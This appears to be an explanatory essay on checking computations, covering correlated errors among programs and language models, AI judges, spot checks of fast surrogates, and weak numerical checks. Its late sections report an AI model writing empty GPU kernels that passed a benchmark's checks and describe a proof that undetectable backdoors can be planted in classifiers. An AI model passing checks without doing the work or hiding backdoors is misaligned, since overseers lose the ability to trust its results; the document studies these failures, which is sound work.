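The last row is the share of agreed answers that are wrong, which is 0.1 out of 81.1 if the errors are independent and 6 out of 92 if they overlap this much. By Bayes' rule, agreement multiplies the odds that A is right by 90 in the first case but only by about 1.6 in the second. The overlapping pair also agrees more often, so frequent agreement alone is not a sign of accuracy.

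### Seismic packages that should have agreed

In the early 1990s, Hatton and Roberts compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, which oil companies use to decide where to drill. Competing companies had developed the packages in secret, but largely from the same published mathematics. Every package processed the same data with the same settings, specified in a 46-page document. The main sequence had 14 steps with published algorithms, and Hatton and Roberts compared the results after each one (Hatton, 1997, *The T-Experiments*).

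After the first step, which only converted the data to another number format, the packages' results agreed to about six significant figures. By the end they agreed to about one, although geologists relied on two or three. Hatton and Roberts found that the disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. Rounding and hardware could not explain the disagreement, because a single package's results had matched to four figures across different machines.

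Several times, they reported a discrepancy to a package's developers, who each time found a fault and removed the discrepancy by correcting it. Different packages differed most from the rest at different steps, so no single package caused the overall disagreement. The results also formed clusters instead of scattering around one value, so an average of all nine would not necessarily have been close to the correct result.

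### Do separately written programs fail separately?

In N-version programming, several teams each write a version of the same program, all the versions run together, and the system not only compares their answers but uses the majority's. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

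Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had been tested on several million cases.

The versions were reliable: the average one failed about 700 of the million tests, and six never failed. If they had failed independently at those rates, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

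Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. To check whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes.

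Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the method, and some of his former students objected that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group that analysed the study, which included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

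Voting is still useful despite this result. According to the reply, three-version systems failed about 40 times per million tests on average, roughly a seventeenth as often as single versions. But based on the published failure rates, these systems would have failed only about once per million tests if their versions had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

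The assumption that programs fail independently is hardest to test in extremely reliable software, where it matters most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption for such software. If two programs each fail once in a million runs, independent failures would coincide once in a trillion runs, and nobody can run enough tests to check that rate.

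### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and revise programs. The experiment covered five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 coincident failures, but there were 429.

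Most of the faulty programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three instead. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Changing the programming language or the agent did not remove the mistake. In 81 of 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

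Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting could not remove the shared mistake. The groups of three that failed at all failed about 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider set of tasks, testing programs by 12 models on 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, or 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Varying the prompt made little difference, and no pair of models was more reliable than the best single model.

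### Do errors overlap more as models improve?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both answer incorrectly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and architectures.

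This 60% is a share of the questions that both models get wrong, while the 60% in the earlier example was a share of all A's errors, including those where B was right. If B errs on half of the questions that A gets wrong, and chooses A's answer on 60% of that half, it repeats only 30% of A's errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply by being right:

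similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. The full version of Goel and colleagues' similarity measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. In the example with overlapping errors, observed agreement is 0.92 and chance agreement is 0.811, so the similarity is about 0.58. Independent solvers would score 0. Across 130 models, they found that similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

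Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code. The stronger models they tested failed in more distinctive ways, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones shared. The difference may come from the task, since a multiple-choice question offers every model the same few wrong answers. It's still unclear which result holds for today's leading models, because none of these comparisons included them.

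How much overlap a researcher finds also depends on how much they expect by chance. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of the questions are hard, and two models each get half of the hard questions and all of the easy ones right. Each model is wrong on 10% of questions, but both are wrong on 5% instead of the 1% that independence predicts, even if neither influences the other. Goel and colleagues checked for this and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

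Researchers can correct for such effects, but the correction may hide shared errors that matter to an evaluator. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question, which helps identify pairs that are unusually alike. But if every model gives the same wrong answer, their agreement looks normal after the adjustment, even though a second model would not help catch the error.

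### AI judges of AI

Developers often use one language model to grade another, and shared errors distort the grades. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. If the judge is right on 80% of questions, a perfect model would score 80%, while a copy of the judge would score 100%. In their data, judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, and underestimated stronger ones. A judge that grades this way can't recognise an answer better than its own, which evaluating superhuman output requires.

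Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge whether free-text answers were correct, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, where the correct answers were known, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company reduces this bias only if the judge and the model it grades make different mistakes.

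### Where independence comes from

Numerical analysts often know how two solvers differ. For example, one might approximate a temperature field by its values on a grid and the other by a sum of waves, so their approximation errors have different forms. If both use the same formula for cloud formation, their agreement does not test that formula, but the analyst knows this in advance.

Language models differ most obviously in training data, architecture and developer. Kim and colleagues found that models sharing a developer or an architecture made more similar errors, but that the errors of models sharing neither still overlapped. Goel and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to prevent this overlap. Drawing more samples from one model adds even less independent evidence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*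 (2026) estimates that ten agents running the same model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from different companies, on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests the causes may include overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures. However, some of this correlation would arise even if the models shared no mistakes, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. If three forecasters correctly gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors would be perfectly correlated.

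Nobody can yet predict how much two models' errors will overlap by looking at how the models were built, so an evaluator has to measure the overlap on questions with known answers. It may be larger on the questions that matter, where the answers aren't known. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs failed together more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones.

### What disagreement still shows

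If a problem has one correct answer and two solvers give different answers, at least one is wrong, whether or not their errors are independent. The rate of disagreement therefore sets a minimum on their error rates. In the example with overlapping errors, A and B differ on 8% of problems, so their error rates must add up to at least 8%, an average of 4% each. The true rate is 10% each, because the errors they share don't show up as disagreements.

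Safety engineers use disagreement between programs as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. In a Swedish railway system, a difference between two programs turns the signals red. An evaluator could likewise withhold any answer on which two models disagree. This would catch 99% of A's mistakes if the models' errors were independent, but 40% if they overlapped as in the example.

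Disagreement between solvers can be a false alarm if their answers differ only by rounding. This had happened in an earlier experiment, so Knight and Leveson gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers. Problems with several correct answers also cause false alarms, and Nogueira and colleagues left out six such problems for that reason. Two models asked for a research plan may recommend different experiments that are both worth doing. Their disagreement can show a reviewer where to look, but it doesn't prove that either plan is wrong.

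## How far can spot checks against a slow trusted solver vouch for a fast AI?

When two fast models give different answers, a trusted solver can show which is right, and it can also expose an error that both share. But engineers use a fast model, or surrogate, because the trusted solver is too slow to run on every case. They therefore run the solver on a few cases and infer how the surrogate did on the rest.

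Jakeman and colleagues call jobs that need so many runs "outer-loop processes", because another calculation wraps around the simulation and runs it repeatedly. For example, to forecast how much ice the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland will lose, scientists first infer the friction beneath it from the measured speed of the ice. Many friction maps fit the measurements, and scientists have to run the model forward from each one. They might use a surrogate for 10,000 maps and repeat 100 of those runs with the conventional model. Likewise, a chemist can screen 10,000 molecules with a learned potential and repeat the calculation for 100 of them with density functional theory.

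### How many checks are enough?

Suppose the surrogate fails on a share p of cases, where a failure means missing the trusted answer by more than a chosen tolerance. A random check finds no failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks find none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the checks are all clean, the evaluator can reject any p that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

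p ≈ 3/n with 95% confidence.

Three hundred clean checks therefore bound the failure rate at about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks, and a solver that needs an hour per case would take almost three and a half years to finish them on one machine. If n checks find one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

The formula applies to a large or continuing supply of cases. In a fixed batch of 10,000 answers with a single wrong one, an evaluator who wants a 95% chance of finding it must check 9,500 of them, which is almost as much work as running the solver on the whole batch.

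The 3/n bound doesn't depend on how the surrogate works, so it is equally valid for a neural network, a language model or a person guessing. But it requires strong assumptions about the sample.

The checked cases must be a random sample of the cases in which people will use the answers, and those depend on the job. Jakeman and colleagues note that a risk assessment needs accurate predictions across many conditions, whereas a design study needs them only along the path the optimiser takes. A random sample from the surrogate's training range would represent neither very well. The checked cases should also be independent, because a hundred neighbouring points in one heatwave may amount to little more than one check.

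The evaluator must draw the sample after the surrogate has given its answers. If the developers know which cases the evaluator will check, they can add those cases to the training data. Retraining the surrogate on the failures causes the same problem, because the old sample no longer represents unseen cases. Fresh samples help, but repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. A surrogate that fails on 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 checks. If its developers make 20 changes that don't improve it, and test it on 300 fresh cases after each, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once.

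### Choosing which cases to check

A purely random sample spends most of its checks on ordinary cases. Suppose 500 of 10,000 wing simulations are close to stall, where the airflow separates from the wing and prediction is hard. Of 300 random checks, only about 15 will be near stall, and even if all 15 are clean, the failure rate there could still be as high as 18%. Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups and samples each separately. With 150 clean checks near stall and 150 clean checks elsewhere, the upper bound on the failure rate near stall falls to about 2%, but the bound on the overall failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

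Evaluators can also check the cases on which the surrogate seems least certain. Some surrogates estimate their own uncertainty. For others, developers train several networks and measure how much their answers differ. Checking the least certain cases finds failures faster if the uncertainty estimates are good. But the failure rate among those cases doesn't estimate the overall rate, and evaluators may never check cases where the surrogate is confident but wrong.

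To keep the guarantee, the evaluator has to give every case a known, nonzero chance of selection and weight each result by the inverse of that chance. For example, suppose the evaluator checks 10% of the 1,000 least certain answers and 1% of the other 9,000, and finds 5 failures in the first group and 1 in the second. Each failure in the first group represents 10 answers and the one in the second represents 100, so the estimate is 150 failures in 10,000, or 1.5%. The raw rate among the 190 checked answers is 3.2%. The estimate is very imprecise because two-thirds of it comes from one failure among the more certain answers.

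If earlier results influence which cases are checked next, the evaluator must record each case's chance of selection when making the choice. The evaluator must also set the stopping rule beforehand, because someone who stops whenever the record looks good will tend to report an error rate that is too low.

### Correcting the fast answers

The checks can also improve an estimate. Suppose 10,000 fast answers average 5.0, and on 100 random cases the trusted answer minus the fast one averages 0.2. The obvious correction is to add the two:

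corrected mean = average of all fast answers + average of (trusted − fast) on the checked cases

This gives 5.2. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05, and the 95% interval is 5.2 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or about 5.2 ± 0.1.

Suppose the trusted answers have a standard deviation of 2. An evaluator who averaged only the 100 trusted answers would get an interval of about ± 0.4, and would need 1,600 checks to match the width of the corrected interval. Someone who treated the fast answers as true, and the 10,000 cases as a sample from a larger population, would report about 5.0 ± 0.04, a narrow interval that excludes the better estimate.

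*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends this method to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. It notes that the version for averages is the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used. The method remains valid when the predictions are bad, although the interval widens. But the checked cases must come from the same population as the rest, or the evaluator must model the difference. The surrogate also must not have been trained on the checked answers. When trusted answers are too scarce to set some aside, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) uses them both to train the surrogate and to correct its predictions. It splits the answers into parts and uses each part to correct the predictions of a model trained on the others.

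With a poor surrogate, the simple correction can give a wider interval than the trusted answers alone. If the differences had a standard deviation of 2.5 in the example, the interval would be ± 0.5 instead of ± 0.4. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the fast answers by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the surrogate.

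Simulation specialists call this a control variate, a quantity with a known average that is quick to compute and helps to estimate a slower one. With the best weight and a very large number of fast answers, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be without them, where ρ is the correlation between fast and trusted answers. A correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of checks needed by about 80%, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only 25%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing how many trusted answers to collect, and warns that researchers who count predictions as if they were trusted answers will plan studies that are too small.

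The correction applies to the average and doesn't repair individual answers. In the worked example, a typical fast answer is still about half a unit from the trusted one after the evaluator adds 0.2 to it.

Delayed-acceptance sampling uses the trusted solver more heavily and gets a stronger result. It suits problems such as inferring the friction beneath a glacier, which researchers often solve with a random walk. At each step, the program proposes a change to the friction map and calculates how plausible the new map is, given the glacier's measured speeds. It moves to the new map with a probability that depends on how plausible that map is compared with the current one. Over many steps, it visits each map in proportion to its plausibility.

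In the delayed version, the surrogate screens the proposals. Let S be the ratio of the new map's plausibility to the old one's according to the surrogate, and T the same ratio according to the trusted solver. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the steps are:

1. Let the proposal through with probability min(1, S). Otherwise stay at the old map.
2. If it gets through, run the trusted solver and accept the proposal with probability min(1, T/S).

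Suppose the surrogate scores the new map as twice as plausible as the old one, but the trusted solver gives them equal scores. A proposed move from the old map to the new one always passes the first step and passes the second half the time. The reverse move passes the first step half the time and always passes the second. Both moves are therefore accepted equally often, as they should be for equally plausible maps, so the surrogate's error cancels out.

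In the long run, the walk visits the maps in the same proportions as it would with the trusted solver alone. The surrogate's errors slow the walk but don't bias the result, unless the surrogate gives a plausible map zero probability, in which case the walk may never reach that map. The saving in computing time is modest compared with spot checking. If the surrogate screens out 80% of proposals, the trusted solver must still run on the other 20%, which may be thousands of cases.

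### Was the surrogate worth using?

Spot checks measure a surrogate's errors, but a surrogate can be accurate without saving any time. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, argues that confusing accuracy with time savings has made researchers overoptimistic. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, provide the most thorough evidence. They searched for articles that used machine learning to solve fluid-flow equations and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster.

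McGreivy and Hakim judged those claims by two rules. First, the comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a conventional solver also runs much faster on a coarser grid. Second, the conventional method must be efficient for the equation being solved. Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule.

They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional methods, which beat the machine-learning solver in seven. The most cited of the ten had reported a speedup of up to 1,000 times, which fell to 7 times against the stronger method. In another, a solver that had seemed up to 1,000 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower. Most of the ten dealt with one- or two-dimensional problems in simple shapes, so the results may not carry over to complicated ones. The review also left out weather forecasting.

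Unfavourable results were hard to find. Of the 76 articles that reported a win, 80% gave the relative speed or compute in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim compared these with 60 articles on PINNs. They had reason to think the researchers knew their method was slower, but only 8% of the abstracts mentioned it. McGreivy and Hakim regard this as evidence of biased reporting, but not proof.

Later results are mixed. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (Chatain, 2025) supports the sceptical view and offers a conventional method, DeepFDM, as a stronger baseline. *FD-Bench* (2025) argues that neural solvers may be able to replace traditional ones. It reports that they beat numerical solvers on coarser grids and ran up to several hundred times faster, and it attributes the advantage to longer time steps, which would make a conventional solver unstable.

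*FD-Bench* addresses the first of McGreivy and Hakim's rules by including coarser grids, but it may not meet the second. Its speed comparison used a pseudo-spectral solver, which represents the flow as a sum of waves. When McGreivy and Hakim replaced a solver of this kind for the same equations, the speedup fell from 1,000 to 7.

Even a fair comparison of accuracy can mislead if it measures the wrong quantity. Suppose the true solution is sin x + 0.01 sin 100x, a large wave with a tiny ripple. A surrogate that misses the ripple has an error of 1%. But the slope of the solution is cos x + cos 100x, in which the ripple is as large as the wave, so the surrogate's error in the slope is about 71%. Heat flow and friction at a surface depend on such slopes.

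Duraisamy explains why neural networks tend to make this kind of error. He trained one on a sum of four waves of equal height, and the shortest took 158 times as many training steps to learn as the longest. He considers weather forecasting an unusually favourable case, because decades of data exist for the system forecasters want to predict, and the usual scores reward large-scale patterns. A forecast could miss every medium-sized feature and still score well.

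### Record-breaking weather

Forecasts of record-breaking weather show how the choice of cases and reference can change the verdict on a model. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on heat, cold and wind beyond the local records of 1979–2017. The models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew as the margin increased. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models are structurally limited in predicting unprecedented conditions.

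Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute that inference. Keeping only the days that turned out to be extreme breaks the random-sampling condition, and it makes even a perfect forecast of the average outcome, which is what training on squared error aims for, look too low. Suppose a forecaster knows that tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and so forecasts 38°C. Days that pass a record of 40°C will average about 41°C, so the forecast will look 3 degrees too low. On days above 42°C, it will look almost 5 degrees too low.

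This study and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore both tested AI systems that issue a range of possible outcomes. Both compared these systems with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble on weather over land in 2022, using scores that count false alarms as well as missed records. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI systems predicted heat records 21% and 24% better than the ensemble three days ahead. The records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble in 39–45% of cases, compared with 9–21% for the AI systems. Statistical correction lowered the ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the AI systems still had better overall scores.

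Van Velthoven and colleagues also found an AI advantage for heat, which grew when records were broken by a wide margin. In forecasts made two days ahead, for records broken by two local standard deviations, the four AI systems scored 55–62% better than the physics-based ensemble. But only 28 readings in the data were that extreme, and several may have come from the same heatwave. Most of the improvement came from giving lower probabilities to records that didn't happen, since the ensemble predicted such extremes about eight times too often. On the 28 readings themselves, the error of one AI system, WeatherNext 2, was 18% larger than the ensemble's. The results for wind were mixed, and one AI system did worse than the ensemble throughout.

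The choice of reference mattered even more. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated their comparison using the starting fields of the European centre's own high-resolution forecast as the reference instead of ERA5. For temperatures in general at two days ahead, three of the four AI systems had beaten the physics-based ensemble against ERA5, but their errors were 43–61% larger than the ensemble's against the new reference. The fourth, WeatherNext 2, which had been trained partly on those starting fields, kept its lead.

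They also re-examined the older AI models on heat and cold records from 2020. All three beat the high-resolution forecast when scored against ERA5 and lost to it when scored against that forecast's own starting fields, although the forecasts and the selected events were the same. In each case, the forecasts that had most in common with the reference scored better. Station measurements are a more independent reference, and Wessel and colleagues report that these confirmed their results for heat.

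### What the sample can miss

Neither the 3/n bound nor the corrected average protects against rare, very large errors. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 fast answers in the worked case are each 1,000 too low. They pull the average down by 1, but 100 random checks have a 90% chance of missing all ten. The evaluator would then report 5.2 ± 0.1 when the true average is about 6.2. The interval is valid only if the average of 100 differences follows a bell curve, and it doesn't when a few rare values dominate. If a single error can be as large as 1,000, the evaluator can say only that very large errors affect at most about 3% of answers, so the average could be off by as much as 30.

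The solver may also be unable to handle some cases, because it becomes unstable or would take months. If it can't handle 5% of them, the overall failure rate could still be as high as about 6% after 300 clean checks on the others. The cases it can't handle are often the ones people wanted a surrogate for. Jakeman and colleagues recommend that developers state separately the conditions under which they validated a model and those under which they will apply it. For the glacier, validation might use the last decade's movement of the line where the ice begins to float, while the application is a forecast of the glacier's mass in 2100. A random sample from the validation conditions can't bound the errors under the application conditions.

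A trusted solver can be wrong, and then the corrected average has the same bias. If the solver's answers in the worked case are 0.3 too high on average, the correction moves the estimate from 5.0 to 5.2 when the truth is about 4.9.

Surrogates may copy such errors or avoid them. In *The Symbol of the Surrogate*, Patel (2026) trained networks on a simple equation that moves waves along without changing their height. The numerical scheme that supplied the training data wrongly shrank short waves to about 40% of their height at each step, and the networks learned to do the same. Such a network would score almost perfectly on new runs of the same scheme. Patel exposed the fault by feeding the networks single waves, for which the exact answer is known.

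In *Neural Emulator Superiority*, Koehler and Thuerey (2025) found that some networks trained only on a coarse solver's output came closer than that solver to a more accurate reference. A coarse solver's errors follow a pattern that depends on wavelength, and a network with a simpler form may not reproduce that pattern on waves unlike those in its training data. They proved that a network can outperform the solver it was trained on for three basic equations, under certain conditions. An evaluator who used the coarse solver as the reference would count the improvement as an error.

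All these errors are accidental, but a dishonest developer could hide a fault on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any classifier, such a developer can produce a second version with a hidden backdoor. Anyone with a secret key can change this version's answer to almost any input by altering the input slightly. A checker who has limited computing power and can only submit inputs and see the answers can't feasibly find even one input on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe. For certain simple kinds of network, and under further assumptions, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can inspect the whole model.

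The 3/n bound still holds under the theorem for ordinary inputs, because the two versions behave alike there, so random checks can still bound how often the model fails on them. But the bound doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker, because the evaluator didn't sample from inputs of that kind. Keeping the choice of checks secret doesn't help either if the faults lie only on inputs that an honest sample would almost never contain.

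### What would the trusted solver be for code, research or advice?

For some programs, a slow but simple version can serve as the trusted solver. For example, an evaluator can compare a fast route planner's answers on small maps with the results of trying every route, though this becomes impossible on large maps. Where no such version exists, evaluators usually rely on an expert reviewer instead. If a careful review takes two hours, 300 reviews take one person about 15 weeks.

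Checking a research claim may mean repeating the experiment. If each replication takes one researcher three months, 300 replications would take 75 years of work. Ten are more feasible, but even if all ten succeed, they don't rule out a failure rate of up to 26%. A replication can also fail when the claim is correct, for example because a sample was contaminated, so some of the failures will be false alarms.

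When an AI gives advice, the only trusted answer to check it against may be what happens afterwards. As with bail decisions, nobody learns how the rejected option would have turned out. A randomised trial could compare clients who receive the AI's advice with clients who receive the usual advice. It would measure the average benefit, but it couldn't show which pieces of advice were bad, and the results might take years.

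Expert judgements are expensive, so evaluators can combine them with automatic scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) does this with prediction-powered inference. An AI judge might grade 10,000 answers and people might grade 100 of them. The differences between the human and AI grades on those 100 answers then correct the judge's average, including any tendency to favour models like itself. How much human work this saves depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones.

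The corrected average estimates the grade that the experts would have given all 10,000 answers, so it includes their mistakes. If the experts recognise half of all errors, and every error is equally easy to spot, 300 clean reviews bound the true error rate at about 2% instead of 1%. Superhuman output may contain errors that no available expert can recognise, and no number of clean reviews can bound how common those are.

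## What happened when AI systems were optimised against numerical checks?

Optimisation caused false passes long before language models, because engineers used computers to search for the design that scored best in a simulation. When a search compares thousands of designs, a numerical error that overstates one design's performance can put it at the top of the list.

Structural engineers encountered this in topology optimisation, which decides where to put a limited amount of material to make a part as stiff as possible. The program divides the part into small squares and makes each one solid or empty. Searches that used the simplest finite elements often produced checkerboards, in which solid squares touch only at their corners. A real checkerboard would bend easily because each corner would act as a hinge. The simulation overestimated its stiffness because the simplest elements connect neighbouring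 squares only through their corners and cannot bend realistically.

Searching on a finer grid produced a finer checkerboard. Some engineers switched to more accurate elements, which corrected the evaluation. Others added a filter that averages over neighbouring squares, which kept the search away from designs that the simulation evaluated incorrectly.

Researchers who evolved simulated creatures had a similar problem with energy. Euler's method, the simplest way to step a simulation forward, treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this multiplies the energy by 1 + (2πfΔt)² at every step, where f is the number of bounces per second and Δt is the time step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by a factor of 1.48 each second at one bounce per second, and by a factor of 33 at three. A search for fast swimmers would therefore favour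 creatures that twitch quickly. Karl Sims, who evolved swimming and walking creatures in 1994, warned that the creatures would inevitably exploit any energy leak, even one caused by rounding. Shorter time steps or a method that conserves energy better can remove most of this false gain.

### A plain numerical check for GPU kernels

The clearest recent evidence comes from GPU kernels, which are programs that run in thousands of parallel threads on a graphics processor. The speed of these kernels largely determines how fast AI models run, so developers now ask AI systems to write faster ones. A new kernel has to compute the same function as a slower reference program. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, runs both on a few random inputs and accepts the new kernel if every number in its output satisfies

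|new − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|.

Developers also use verdicts of this kind as rewards in training. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examines what the check can miss. One problem it covers uses softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The list has 393,216 numbers, so the average fraction is about 0.0000025. The check tolerates an error of 0.01, about four thousand times as much, so a kernel that returns zero everywhere passes every trial.

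Checking that the fractions add up to 1 would catch the all-zeros answer, but not a kernel that ignores its input and writes 1/393,216 everywhere. The problem is that the original test uses a fixed tolerance for outputs of very different sizes. An all-zeros answer would fail on a list of fewer than about 160 numbers between 0 and 1, because at least one correct fraction would exceed the tolerance.

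The choice of inputs can also hide errors. Du and colleagues point out that the official inputs lie between 0 and 1. A common operation called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a kernel that leaves it out still gives the right answer on these inputs. Testing a thousand more random inputs from the same range would not reveal the omission.

In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write kernels for 100 KernelBench problems, retrying each until it passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the 100 passing kernels were empty and computed nothing. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues found these two by counting how often each kernel accessed memory, since a working kernel has to read its input and write its output.

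The empty kernels were supposed to compute ELU and hardtanh, two functions that leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged. If the test inputs lay in that range and the program, like the frozen solver, left its input unchanged, its answers would have been correct, which may be why it passed. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed without noticing or had stopped too early, but in either case, retrying until a kernel passes selects for false passes. The count of two is a minimum, because they reached a verdict on only 28 of the 100 kernels.

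### Seeding faults to measure a check

A few false passes show that a check is weak, but not how weak. To measure this, Du and colleagues used mutation analysis, a larger version of the blind test in which Knupp inserted mistakes into Salari's flow program. They took working kernels for 188 problems and applied about 120 rules, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, to produce 10,303 faulty versions. They then removed duplicates and versions that would not compile.

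Because some of the remaining changes might have been harmless, Du and colleagues counted a change as a fault only if they found an input on which the altered kernel failed and the original passed. This left 7,384 detectable faults. The official check, which uses five random inputs per problem, missed 1,248 of them (16.9%).

| Kind of fault | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Adding instead of subtracting | 8.7% |
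| Indexing | Swapping rows and columns | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Breaking ties the wrong way | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skipping the end of a list | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Not waiting for other threads | 27.8% |
| Precision | Storing results with fewer digits | 78.6% |

The checks miss boundary faults because the test inputs have convenient sizes. A kernel might process numbers in blocks of 256 and skip any left over. It would process a list of 1,024 numbers correctly but leave out the last 232 numbers in a list of 1,000.

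Precision faults pass the check because the errors they cause are usually smaller than its tolerance. A 16-bit number has about three significant digits, so rounding to this format usually changes a value by at most 0.05%, while the check allows 1%. The error can be much larger on other inputs. If a kernel keeps a running total in 16 bits and adds ones, the total sticks at 2,048 because the format cannot store 2,049. The kernel would add 1,000 ones correctly but return 2,048 for 10,000 ones.

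The overall figure of 16.9% depends on the mix of seeded faults, nearly half of which were arithmetic. It is not an estimate of how many of an AI's errors would escape, because an AI may make different mistakes. To check this, Du and colleagues asked a language model for 60 optimised kernels, three of which were wrong. One did not compile, and the other two had faults from the seeded families, but two faults are too few to show whether an AI's mistakes generally resemble the seeded ones.

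Well-chosen inputs worked much better than additional random ones. Du and colleagues selected inputs for each problem according to which faults they exposed. Two of these caught 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the official five. Because the same faults had guided the selection, they repeated it using half the faults and tested on the other half, where two inputs still caught 94.8%. A good pair was usually one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness. The random input was needed because some faults, such as reading from the wrong place, do not show up if most of the input is zero.

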